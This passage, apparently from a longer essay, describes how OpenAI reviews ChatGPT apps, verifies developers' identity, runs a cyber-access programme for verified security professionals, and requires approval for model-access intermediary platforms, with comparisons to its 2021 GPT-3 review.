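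OpenAI also reviews the apps that developers want to offer inside ChatGPT. It began accepting submissions to an app directory there in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Apps had to follow OpenAI's usage policies and be suitable for all audiences. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* advises that the strongest apps are "tightly scoped", a quality the company's reviewers had also looked for in 2021. This review is much more like the one for Apple's App Store than the GPT-3 review was, because OpenAI controls where people find the apps. A developer OpenAI turns down can still use the API to offer a similar product elsewhere.

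Some newer checks apply to the customer more than to the product. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced organisation verification, which requires developers to provide a government-issued identity document before they can use certain advanced models through the API. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives security professionals who verify their identity wider use of its models' hacking abilities. Like the waitlist, these measures decide who may use a capability, but an identity document is harder to fake than a 200-word description of a start-up.

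Under the remaining approval rule, anyone who runs what OpenAI calls a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service through which third parties can use its models directly, must get approval beforehand. The rule does not cover an application merely because OpenAI's models power its features. Presumably, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models would need approval and a copywriting tool would not. In 2021 OpenAI had refused thin wrappers around GPT-3 as too open-ended. A general chat app that sends every message straight to an OpenAI model is much like those wrappers, and the policy does not make clear whether it needs approval.
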